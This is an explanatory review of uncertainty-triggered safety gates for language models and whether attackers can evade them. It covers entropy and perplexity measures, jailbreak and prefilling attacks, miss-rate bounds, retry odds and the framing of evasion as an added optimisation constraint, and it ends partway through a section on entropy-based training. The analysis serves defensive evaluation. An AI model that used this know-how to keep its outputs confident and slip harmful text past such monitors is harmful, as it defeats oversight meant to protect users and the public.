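# Can attackers evade safety mechanisms that trigger only when a language model is uncertain?

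## What an uncertainty-triggered safeguard is

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon. The training is imperfect, so developers add safeguards that operate while the model is in use. Some inspect everything that passes through. Others stay idle most of the time. A program computes a score for how uncertain the model is, and a safety check or an intervention starts only when the score exceeds a threshold. Such a rule is an *uncertainty gate*.

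An uncertainty-triggered safeguard can miss harmful text that the model produces with confidence (a *confident harmful output*), because such text keeps the uncertainty score below the threshold that triggers the safety mechanism. How often this happens, and whether an attacker can cause it deliberately, depends a good deal on what the score measures. Researchers use "uncertainty" for several different quantities.

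### Token entropy

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

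*Token entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v \ln p_v$$

*V* is the vocabulary and *p_v* is the probability of token *v*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02. The two terms are about 0.020 and 0.078, so the entropy is about 0.10 nats. An even split over four tokens gives ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four tokens. The "thanks for" example has an entropy of 1.21 nats, fairly close to that maximum. Real vocabularies are much larger, so their maximum is much higher, at about 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens. Some authors divide the entropy by its maximum so that the score always runs from 0 to 1.

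Low entropy means a confident prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to what the tokens mean, or to whether anyone should be reading them.

The choice of threshold can also depend on *temperature*, a number that the logits are divided by before the softmax step. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The entropy falls from 1.21 nats to about 0.94 and about 0.20, respectively, although the model and the text have not changed. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore does not carry over to another, unless the program computes the score before applying the temperature.

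Entropy also varies a great deal within a single answer. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that describe objects absent from a picture, gives figures on the 0-to-1 scale. At the points where the model committed to an answer, the middle 80% of values lay between 0.008 and 0.059. When the model wrote long captions, 71.6% of steps lay above that band. A designer therefore has to decide which steps count, and whether to use their average, peak or trend.

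### Perplexity, semantic entropy and attention entropy

The *surprise* of the token that appears is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.98 has a surprise of 0.02, and one with probability 0.02 has a surprise of 3.9. Entropy is the average surprise to expect before the software picks a token, given the probabilities of all the possible tokens. The literature does not always keep the two measures separate. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) computes its "entropy" from the surprise of the tokens in the answer, and several other groups do much the same.

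*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprise over a text of *T* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Safeguards usually measure the perplexity of the prompt, because some automated attacks produce strings of nonsense characters. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that splits it into chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk scores high. The second filter can catch a short string of nonsense in a long, ordinary prompt, where averaging over the whole prompt would hide it.

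*Semantic entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, regardless of wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a measure that treats them as different answers will overstate the uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore sample several answers to the same question, group those that entail each other, and calculate the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also describes, the probability of a group is its share of the sampled answers. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the entropy is about 0.80 nats.

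This measure is calculated from the model's answers, and the simple version needs only their text. Farquhar and colleagues built it to catch arbitrary errors, such as when a model names one drug target in answer to a medical question and a different one when asked again. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

*Attention entropy* is computed from a model's internal attention weights. When a transformer (the usual type of language model) processes a token, these weights set how much information it draws from each earlier token. The weights add up to 1, so the same entropy formula applies. A low value means that the model concentrates on a few earlier tokens, and a high value means that it spreads its attention widely. This differs from uncertainty about the next token, since a model can draw on a whole page of context and still give a single continuation a probability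 of 0.98. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the raw value as an unreliable sign of risk, because harmless prompts may spread attention widely while short malicious ones may concentrate it. It compares the value with a baseline measured while the model reads the same prompt.

Researchers also compute next-token entropy at a model's intermediate layers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks this entropy across a prompt's tokens and finds that its average separates jailbreaks from ordinary requests only weakly, while steady upward or downward trends separate them better.

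### The gate, step by step

Whatever the measure of uncertainty, a program computes a score *s* and compares it with a threshold *θ*. The safeguard acts if *s* > *θ*; otherwise, the model continues as it would without the safeguard.

Safeguards differ in when they measure uncertainty. A perplexity filter can run before the model writes anything. Rubenbauer and colleagues wait for the first ten tokens of the answer. Other designs check throughout the answer, sometimes only at natural breaks. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which is about reasoning errors rather than safety, checks only between reasoning steps.

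A common way to set the threshold *θ* is to compute scores for a set of harmless prompts and place *θ* at some percentile of those scores. Rubenbauer and colleagues use the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the harmless prompts in the calibration set score above the threshold. A higher threshold would disturb fewer ordinary users but miss more attacks. Some designs don't use a fixed threshold. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics* compares each value with the entropy seen so far in the same answer, so a modest rise in an otherwise very confident text can still trigger the intervention.

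Once the safeguard detects uncertainty, the bluntest response is to refuse the request. Gentler options are to insert a safety reminder into the text the model is continuing, or to have the model ask the user what they mean. Developers can also steer the model by altering its internal computations. Dang and colleagues do this with a strength that grows with the accumulated signal instead of switching on at one point. The safeguard can also pass the case to a slower, stronger checker.

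Some safeguards use entropy but are not uncertainty gates in this sense. The one in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) inserts reminders when entropy falls below a threshold, so it triggers when the model is more certain.

### Why designers like it

Developers use uncertainty as a trigger mostly because it is easy to measure. The model already computes probabilities for every token, and working out their entropy takes little extra arithmetic. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's report on protecting its Gemini models, says that a careful implementation of perplexity might add no computation at all. Semantic entropy takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers per question in their main experiments. *Semantic Entropy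 Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a small predictor to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

A gate also needs little or no training. Developers train a safety classifier on labelled examples of harmful text and have to update it as harms and attacks change. Rubenbauer and colleagues set their threshold using only harmless prompts, and they say a main advantage of their design is that it requires no knowledge of particular attacks.

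Safeguards that trigger rarely are also appealing because they leave most ordinary traffic alone. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that existing methods for steering a model as it writes often change answers that would have been safe without them. Their own remedy selects by a safety score instead of uncertainty.

An uncertainty-triggered safeguard is useful only if uncertainty is connected with harm, and the case for that connection rests on an analogy and a hypothesis. The analogy comes from research on reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy preserved or improved performance on reasoning benchmarks. This suggests that a minority of uncertain tokens mark the points where an answer can take different directions. If so, those points are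 sensible places to intervene.

Rubenbauer and colleagues hypothesize that a model with good safety training is confident both when it answers harmless questions and when it refuses plainly harmful ones. They argue that an attack that gets past the refusal pushes the model into text with little precedent in its training, which should raise its uncertainty. They expect no such rise in models without much safety training. The hypothesis is plausible, but it describes how safety training tends to affect a model's probabilities, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

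### Two uncertainties that are easy to confuse

A safety classifier is a separate component that estimates whether a text is harmful. Some safeguards trigger when this classifier, rather than the language model, is uncertain. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to a language model to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and the probability that it is safe. When the two are close, the system sends the request to a more careful procedure.

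Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, while the classifier's uncertainty is about harm, so either can be high when the other is low. A model writing a birthday poem may have dozens of good candidates for the next adjective, so its token entropy is high, but a classifier would be certain that the poem is harmless. If a user asks about mixing cleaning products, the model may produce a standard paragraph with hardly any entropy while a classifier is uncertain about what the user intends.

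*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take both images and text. Its central criticism of triggers that rely on entropy alone is that high entropy may reflect only a choice between two equally safe phrasings, while a step can be "confidently committed to an unsafe assumption with very low entropy". Its method combines entropy with a learned estimate of risk and has the model ask a clarifying question when the combined score is high. We can therefore infer little about gates on token entropy from the evidence on classifiers that escalate doubtful cases, even where papers on both use the word "uncertain".

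### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. People write jailbreaks by hand, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play, or use software to search for a wording that works.

In *prefilling*, the attacker fixes the first tokens of the model's reply, and the model continues from them. This works because safety training tends to concentrate on the opening of an answer, where refusals normally appear. Fang and colleagues explain that once the opening is compliant, the probabilities of later tokens are much as they were before safety training.

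A *fixed attack* comes from an existing collection, and the tester does not change it to suit the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the defence under test. The difference is especially important in this literature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them. Rubenbauer and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that attackers will not optimise prompts to evade entropy-based detection.

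Two rates summarise most experiments. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. It depends on both the model and the attack. Fang and colleagues ran five published jailbreak methods against two small open models from 2024, with no added defences. The success rates ranged from 7% to 23.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 28% to 84.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

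The success rate also depends on how success is judged. Rubenbauer and colleagues first used a language model as the judge, but it refused to assess 33 of 50 answers, so they searched the answers for refusal phrases instead. Such a search counts a useless or evasive answer as a success if it contains none of those phrases.

The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard flags. The Gemini report warns that a perplexity filter may raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which a model rates as improbable even though they are not suspicious. An attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a safeguard that refuses everything would reduce attack success to zero.

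What an attacker can do also depends on their access. In a *black-box* setting, which gives the least access, the attacker sends prompts and sees only the outputs. They can observe an uncertainty gate only through its effects, such as a refusal or an unexpected question.

Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens they generate. Rubenbauer and colleagues cite OpenAI's API as an example, and they need the probabilities to run their detector from outside the service. An attacker who receives these probabilities can estimate much of what the gate computes.

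An attacker with the full weights (a *white-box* setting) can calculate every score in this section exactly, including attention entropy, and can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that lower them. Anyone running a private copy of the model can leave the gate out, so the weights are mainly useful for developing attacks on a hosted service. NIST notes that attacks found on open-weight models can transfer to closed systems that are accessible only through an interface.

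## Theory: what a threshold on uncertainty leaves uncovered

### Entropy and content

Shannon (1948) introduced entropy into the study of messages in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". He also noted that entropy stays the same when the probabilities are swapped among the outcomes.

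This matters most when a model either refuses or complies. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the model gives a probability of 0.98 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.02 to one that opens a compliant answer. The entropy is about 0.10 nats. If a jailbreak swaps the two probabilities, the model is almost certain to comply, but the entropy is the same. A gate based on entropy that does not trigger on the refusal at this step will therefore not trigger on the compliant answer either.

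The gate is more likely to catch an attack that only partly shifts the model from refusing to complying. Entropy over these two options is highest at an even split, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. As an attack raises the probability of compliance from 0.02 to 0.98, the entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.69 and then falls back to 0.10.

Over a whole answer, entropy measures roughly how many wordings the model could plausibly have produced. Shannon proved that the number of reasonably probable texts of *N* symbols grows as *e* to the power *HN*, where *H* is the entropy per symbol in nats. An average of 0.5 nats is like choosing among 1.6 equally likely tokens at every step, and 1.2 nats is like choosing among 3.3. Entropy is lower for conventional text than for inventive text, and harmful text can be either. A phishing email that imitates a bank follows much the same conventions as the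 bank's real emails, so there is no obvious reason its wording would be harder to predict.

Semantic entropy doesn't close this gap, since ten sampled answers that all contain the same dangerous instructions score 0.

### Four cases

Whether an output is harmful and whether its score exceeds the threshold are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Confident (score at or below the threshold) | Uncertain (score above the threshold) |
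|---|---|---|
| **Harmful output** | The gate stays idle and the text gets through: a miss. Example: a fluent, conventional phishing email. | The safeguard starts: a detection. Example: an answer that wavers between refusing and complying. |
| **Harmless output** | The gate stays idle, as it should. Examples: a stock refusal, a well-known fact. | The safeguard starts for no good reason: a false alarm. Example: the opening of a short story. |

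The safeguard can work only after a detection, and even then the model may ignore a safety reminder. Lowering the threshold moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, use a similar grid for false answers, sorting errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. In three open models, they found confident errors despite knowledge at rates of 9% to 43%. Some methods for reducing errors did well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases. In programming, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the entropy of failing programs overlaps heavily with that of correct ones and is only marginally higher on average. Neither study concerns harmful requests, which a model might treat differently because of its safety training, but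 both show that confidence is poor evidence that an output is acceptable in other respects.

### The miss rate, and who chooses the input

The *miss rate* of a gate is the probability that the score is at or below the threshold, given that the output is harmful:

$$m(\theta) = P(s \le \theta \mid \text{harmful output})$$

The detection rate is 1 − *m*(*θ*), and the false alarm rate is *f*(*θ*). If a gate checks the answer at many points, *s* is the highest score, so harmful text gets through only when every score is at or below the threshold. The definition fits graded designs less well. In the steering method of Dang and colleagues, the equivalent of a miss is harmful text whose attention entropy is too close to the baseline to cause much steering.

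The formula doesn't specify where the harmful outputs come from. In a benchmark, they come from a collection of attacks, and the miss rate is an average over that collection. Suppose a benchmark contains ten kinds of attack that yield equal numbers of harmful outputs, and the gate misses 10% of the outputs from each of nine kinds and 90% from the tenth. The average miss rate is 18%, but an attacker who has noticed the tenth kind can use only that one and get 90% of the resulting harmful outputs past the gate. The attacker can also write an attack that is not in the collection.

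An attacker's chance of success on one try also depends on how often the attack obtains harmful text. It equals that rate multiplied by the gate's miss rate. Suppose one jailbreak obtains harmful text in 60% of tries and the gate misses 20% of it, for an overall success rate of 12%. Another works in only 20% of tries, but the model is confident when it does, so the gate misses 90% and the overall rate is 18%. The first jailbreak succeeds three times as often as the second without the gate, but less often with it. A benchmark built from the most successful jailbreaks against undefended models might well have left out the second.

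The average is still the right number for predicting what happens when people paste in published jailbreaks unchanged, which is probably a large share of the attempts a public chatbot receives. But it isn't the chance of stopping someone who is trying to get past the gate.

### What a single threshold can achieve

Even against a fixed set of attacks, statistics puts a ceiling on what one threshold can do. Take a rule that acts when a score exceeds *t*. As Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, sets out, its detection rate minus its false alarm rate equals the vertical gap, at *t*, between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores. The largest gap at any threshold is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*, written *D* here. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when some threshold separates them perfectly. Since no threshold can beat the largest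 gap,

$$1 - m(\theta) \le f(\theta) + D, \quad\text{so}\quad m(\theta) \ge 1 - f(\theta) - D.$$

The bound does not depend on how common attacks are, because it uses only shares within each group.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, report *D* between refusals and harmful answers for four open models, scoring each answer by its average token entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, *D* is 0.569. If the gate may flag 5% of the refusals, it can detect at most 5% + 56.9% = 61.9% of the harmful answers, so at least 38% pass. For Llama-3.2-3B, *D* is only 0.303, and at least 65% pass. A more generous allowance of false alarms helps less than one might hope:

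| Model | KS statistic | Least share missed at 5% false alarms | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.569 | 38% | 33% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.528 | 42% | 37% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.476 | 47% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.303 | 65% | 60% | 50% |

To catch every harmful answer in each model's sample, the gate would have to flag at least 43% of the refusals from Llama-3.1-8B and 70% of those from Llama-3.2-3B.

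Medical researchers use the same statistic to choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests. In *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*, Klotsche, Ferger and colleagues (2009) report the largest gap for several body measurements as indicators of type 2 diabetes among German patients. For waist circumference, it is 0.26 in men and 0.34 in women. Entropy therefore separates the smaller Llama model's harmful answers from its refusals about as well as waist circumference separates people with diabetes from people without it. That level of separation might help a doctor decide whom to test, but it would not be enough for a diagnosis.

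The figures in the table are minimums, and the true miss rates may be much higher, because the largest gap usually occurs at a threshold with many more false alarms than a designer would accept. One of Baranovski's illustrations uses two bell curves whose centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The largest gap, about 0.55, occurs halfway between the centres, where the rule flags 23% of the lower group. At 5% false alarms, the bound implies that at least 40% of the upper group escapes, while the actual share is 56%.

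The comparison group is also a problem. Here a "false alarm" means flagging a refusal, which does little damage, but a designer worries about interrupting ordinary helpful answers. These probably vary more in wording than stock refusals do. If so, their entropy is higher, and the designer would have to raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, which would let more harmful answers pass. The KS statistic compares only refusals with harmful answers, so it doesn't show how many more would pass.

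The table covers one threshold on one uncertainty score, average token entropy, in four small models. A different score would have its own KS statistic, possibly a better one, so the results don't necessarily apply to uncertainty in general.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each harmful answer passes the gate independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers passes is

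$$1 - (1 - m)^k.$$

With *m* = 0.38 and five tries, this is 1 − 0.62⁵, or about 91%. With the smaller Llama model's 65% miss rate, it is over 99%.

The assumption that tries are independent may be badly wrong. Suppose instead that the request alone determines the score, so that 38% of requests always pass and the rest never do. Five tries at the same request then succeed 38% of the time, the same as one try. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The software draws tokens at random, so repeated answers differ, but answers to the same prompt tend to have similar entropy. An attacker can make the tries less alike by rewording the request.

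The calculation also assumes that every try yields a harmful answer. If only one in four does, the chance of success per try is 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.095, and five tries succeed about 39% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about two dozen tries, which is tedious by hand but easy with a script.

A service could respond by suspending any account that triggers the gate. This would help a lot. If every try produces a harmful answer, the attacker either gets through on the first try or loses the account, so the chance of success on that account stays at 38%. But the rule would also suspend some ordinary users. At a false alarm rate of 5% per conversation, and again assuming independence, someone who holds 20 harmless conversations has a 64% chance of triggering the gate at least once.

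### Evasion as an added constraint

So far the attacker has relied on luck or on noticing which attacks pass. An adaptive attacker goes further and makes low uncertainty part of the aim. Without a gate, the problem is to find an input *x* for which the model's output is harmful. With a gate, the attacker needs an input that also satisfies one more condition:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that the output is harmful and } s(x) \le \theta.$$

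Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) formulated the evasion of image and spam classifiers this way in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They found that the uncertainty condition barely changed how much they had to alter the input.

Having to keep the model's uncertainty below the threshold can't make an attack easier, since any input that succeeds under this condition would also succeed without it. But it may make the attack hardly any harder. The added difficulty depends on how many successful inputs already meet the condition and how hard those are to find.

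An attacker who searches blindly needs on average 1/*m* harmful outputs to get one past the gate, where *m* is the share of harmful outputs that are confident. At a miss rate of 38%, that is about 2.6 outputs. If only one in a thousand harmful outputs were confident, it would be 1,000, and the gate would be a serious obstacle even to a patient attacker. A gate is therefore worth having on its own only if confident harmful outputs are rare or hard to reach. A gate that adds little overhead might be worth including among several defenses under weaker conditions.

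The rarity of confident harmful outputs may not be enough to protect a model, because an attacker can reuse a prompt that works. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), which studies false answers, finds that some high-certainty errors recur consistently across settings instead of appearing at random. If confident harmful outputs recur in the same way, an attacker who finds one after a thousand attempts can repeat it and share the wording with others.

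An attacker who can compute or estimate the score can use it to guide the search, because it shows which attempts came close. Meeting one of the attacker's two conditions may also help meet the other. In the example of refusing and complying, once the probability of compliance passes one half, raising it further makes the attack more reliable and lowers the entropy. This holds only for that choice between two tokens. The rest of the answer has its own entropy, and an input that makes the model comply confidently might still lead to a long passage of uncertain text.

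### Does compliance have to be hesitant?

The best case for the gate is that the attacker's two conditions conflict: safety training makes a model hesitant whenever it complies with a harmful request, so confident harmful outputs hardly exist. Shen and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. During safety training a model practises refusing over and over, until its response *o* to a harmful request *q* is approximately a mixture of learned refusal templates:

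$$P_{\text{aligned}}(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{r \in R} \alpha_r\, P(o \mid r)$$

*R* is the set of templates and *α_r* is the weight of template *r*. Each template is predictable almost word for word, so refusals have low entropy. Like Rubenbauer and colleagues, Shen and colleagues expect high entropy when a jailbreak makes the model produce unfamiliar text instead of these templates.

The argument is convincing for refusals. The formula explains why they are predictable, and Shen and colleagues conclude that their entropy is far below that of a uniform distribution over all possible outputs. But the same is true of almost any sensible text, including a fluent harmful answer. For the gate to be reliable, harmful answers would need a *minimum* entropy, which the formula does not provide. That part of the argument rests on the claim that harmful text is unfamiliar to the model. Some of it surely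 is, but much of it resembles material that was common in the model's training data before safety training, such as sales pitches, chemistry textbooks and computer code.

The KS statistics also show that harmful answers and refusals differ in certainty but overlap a good deal. *D* would be 1 if every harmful answer were less certain than every refusal, but the four reported values run from 0.303 to 0.569. Shen and colleagues also describe a tendency, writing that a model's confident responses are "predominantly" safe refusals.

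The published statistics don't rule out that a harmful answer is always less certain than a refusal of *the same* request would have been. The pooled scores would then overlap because some requests produce more uncertainty than others. Even so, a fixed threshold couldn't reliably separate harmful answers from refusals, because it has to work across all requests. To use the difference, a gate would have to estimate how certain a refusal of the same request would have been, and few designs attempt anything like that.

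*What Intermediate Layers Know* finds that entropy at the middle layers tends to fall over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen models and to rise in Gemma. This fits a tendency to hesitate better than a universal rule, under which entropy should move in the same direction in every model. However, the measurements cover prompts instead of answers. The Llama and Gemma versions are also base models, which have not been through the usual safety training, so the finding is little evidence of what that training does.

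Kim and colleagues inserted safety reminders into the reasoning of their models and compared two triggers, one for entropy above a threshold and one for entropy below it. Across four thresholds, the low-entropy trigger consistently gave higher safety scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models were always uncertain when reasoning unsafely. But the comparison may be unfair, because models are confident at most steps and the low-entropy trigger could simply insert more reminders.

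*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) provides the closest thing to a direct counterexample. It examines a model that produces content its training examples had warned against. Entropy stayed low throughout the introduction and the unwanted content, and rose only at changes of format, such as the start of a code block. The paper calls this "deterministic pattern completion", meaning that once the model has started on a familiar kind of document, the rest follows with near-certainty. A case like this would refute the claim that models are always uncertain when they produce unwanted output, but it does not involve jailbreaking a model trained to refuse, so the narrower claim about safety training could still hold.

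That narrower claim is most plausible at the start of an answer, where the trained refusal competes directly with compliance. Later in the answer, there is less competition. If, as Fang and colleagues explain, the probabilities after a compliant opening are much as they were before safety training, a model that was fluent in some kind of harmful text before that training should still produce it with little uncertainty after such an opening.

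## Measurements: how uncertain models are when they write harmful text

Researchers can check whether a model is uncertain while writing harmful answers by recording its token entropy. The result depends considerably on what they compare those answers with.

### Harmful answers and refusals

Shen and colleagues collected refusals and harmful answers from 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the average token entropy of the two groups.

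| Model | Refusals, mean | Harmful answers, mean | Gap | Cohen's *d* | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Cohen's *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores within the groups, so dividing the gap by *d* gives the last column.

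In all four models, the harmful answers were less certain on average than the refusals, and the differences are too large to be chance. But individual answers vary about as much as the averages differ. For Llama-3.1-8B, a harmful answer one standard deviation below the harmful average has an entropy of about 0.49, almost exactly that of the average refusal. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one harmful answer in six would be at least as confident as the average refusal. This estimate is rough, because entropy can't fall below zero and Shen and colleagues describe the harmful scores as more spread out than the refusal scores.

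The scale of the uncertainty scores also differs between models. The average refusal from Qwen2.5-3B scores 0.911, not far below the average harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B at 1.016. A designer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model.

Shen and colleagues also used word lists to compare the entropy of different kinds of token. Words used to refuse or to name a risk, such as "cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness, such as "Sure" and "steps", had the highest. This fits the idea that safety training makes compliance uncertain. But the willingness list also contains everyday verbs such as "make" and "provide", which may be just as hard to predict in harmless text such as a recipe.

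Part of the gap could also come from the kind of writing that jailbreaks ask for. Five of the six sample attacks in the paper present the request as material for a film or a story, and a model can word fiction in many ways. If most of the 1,000 attempts also ask for fiction, some of the harmful answers showed uncertainty for that reason.

*Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much smaller study, points in the same direction. It tested one attack, which hides a request in convoluted language, on three requests, sampling 25 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Average uncertainty scores ranged from 79 to 164 for the plain requests, which the models refuse, and from 247 to 390 for the convoluted ones. When the larger model first simplified the convoluted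 prompts, the scores fell to between 93 and 213.

These numbers are evidently totals for whole answers, because they are far above the maximum for a single token, which is about 10.4 nats for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. A long answer therefore scores higher than a short refusal even if the model is equally certain of every token, so some of the increase may reflect length. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging.

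### Why refusals score so low

Safety training data are more repetitive than general instruction data, which fits Shen and colleagues' rehearsal account, that models learn to refuse by repeating stock phrases. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a token entropy of about 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instruction data, where lower entropy means more repetition. These figures describe the training text, so they aren't comparable with the scores of a model's answers.

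Kim and Kim (2026) ran something closer to a controlled test in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained each on the same 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, every safety reply opened with a stock refusal and then gave the reasons. In another, the replies gave only the reasons. They measured the entropy of the first token of the answer.

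| Model | Harmful requests, stock refusal in training | Harmful requests, reasons only | Ordinary requests, stock refusal in training | Ordinary requests, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Both versions were about equally safe. No model complied more than 4% of the time on the harmful requests in the table, and on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the two versions of Llama complied 20% and 21% of the time on average. But removing the stock phrase raised Llama's first-token entropy on harmful requests from 0.04 to 1.11.

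The experiment supports the first half of the rehearsal account, that stock phrases make refusals predictable. It also weakens the conclusion Shen and colleagues draw from the gap, that models "know" when they should refuse, because a model can decline a harmful request just as reliably while being quite uncertain how to begin its reply. A developer who rewrites the training replies to sound less mechanical could therefore disrupt an uncertainty gate without making the model any less safe.

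Kim and Kim also tested harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about shooting a photo. In models trained with the stock refusal, first-token entropy on these questions was 0.16 to 0.25, well below that of ordinary requests. These models fully or partly refused 51% to 63% of the questions, so low entropy accompanied refusal for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### The comparison a gate needs

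Most of the answers that a gate checks in a public chatbot are ordinary helpful ones, which Shen and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a service writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the gate catches 6 of the 10. If 5% of the harmless answers exceed the threshold, the gate also interrupts about 500 of them. If 30% do, it interrupts about 3,000. The designer can't predict this percentage from the entropy of refusals.

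Kim and Kim's figures suggest that the uncertainty of refusals is a misleading substitute for the uncertainty of harmful text. In the models that learned the stock phrase, the first token of an answer to an ordinary request had at least 15 times the entropy of the first token of a refusal. A threshold set just above the entropy of refusals would therefore trigger on a large share of ordinary requests. In the models that learned only reasons, refusals started with more uncertainty than ordinary answers. These figures cover only the first token, and the difference may be smaller over a whole answer because the stock phrase is only part of the text.

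Two papers directly compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, and the results of both favour safety mechanisms triggered by uncertainty. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gives its most likely first token a clearly lower probability on two published kinds of jailbreak than on ordinary prompts. The proposed detector adds to the prompt an instruction that encourages a positive reply. This widens the difference because the model becomes noticeably more confident on harmless prompts and only slightly more confident on jailbreaks.

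*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern. A harmless input usually has one or two likely first tokens, and the entropy is different for an attack. The paper's detector is a classifier trained on the probabilities, so it can detect differences that a single entropy threshold would miss.

Together with Kim and Kim's results, these findings suggest that a conventionally trained model may be most certain about its first token when it refuses, less certain when it gives an ordinary answer, and least certain when a jailbreak succeeds. A threshold between the last two could help distinguish successful jailbreaks from ordinary answers. But these measurements cover only the start of the answer, and they use existing attacks that were not designed to keep the model confident.

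*Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) reports that several families of attack raise average token entropy in small models, but that their effect on semantic entropy varies by method.

Dang and colleagues plotted attention entropy over the course of individual answers from three models, for seven jailbreaks and for harmless prompts. The raw value often changed only slightly, and it also fluctuated in answers to harmless prompts. They therefore warn against treating a nonzero signal in any single answer as a sign of harm.

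### When training rewards confidence

Shen and colleagues use the gap between refusals and harmful answers to train models, in a method called *Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning* (SIRL). For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and each answer's reward is its average entropy with the sign reversed:

$$r_i = -\bar{H}(o_i \mid q), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

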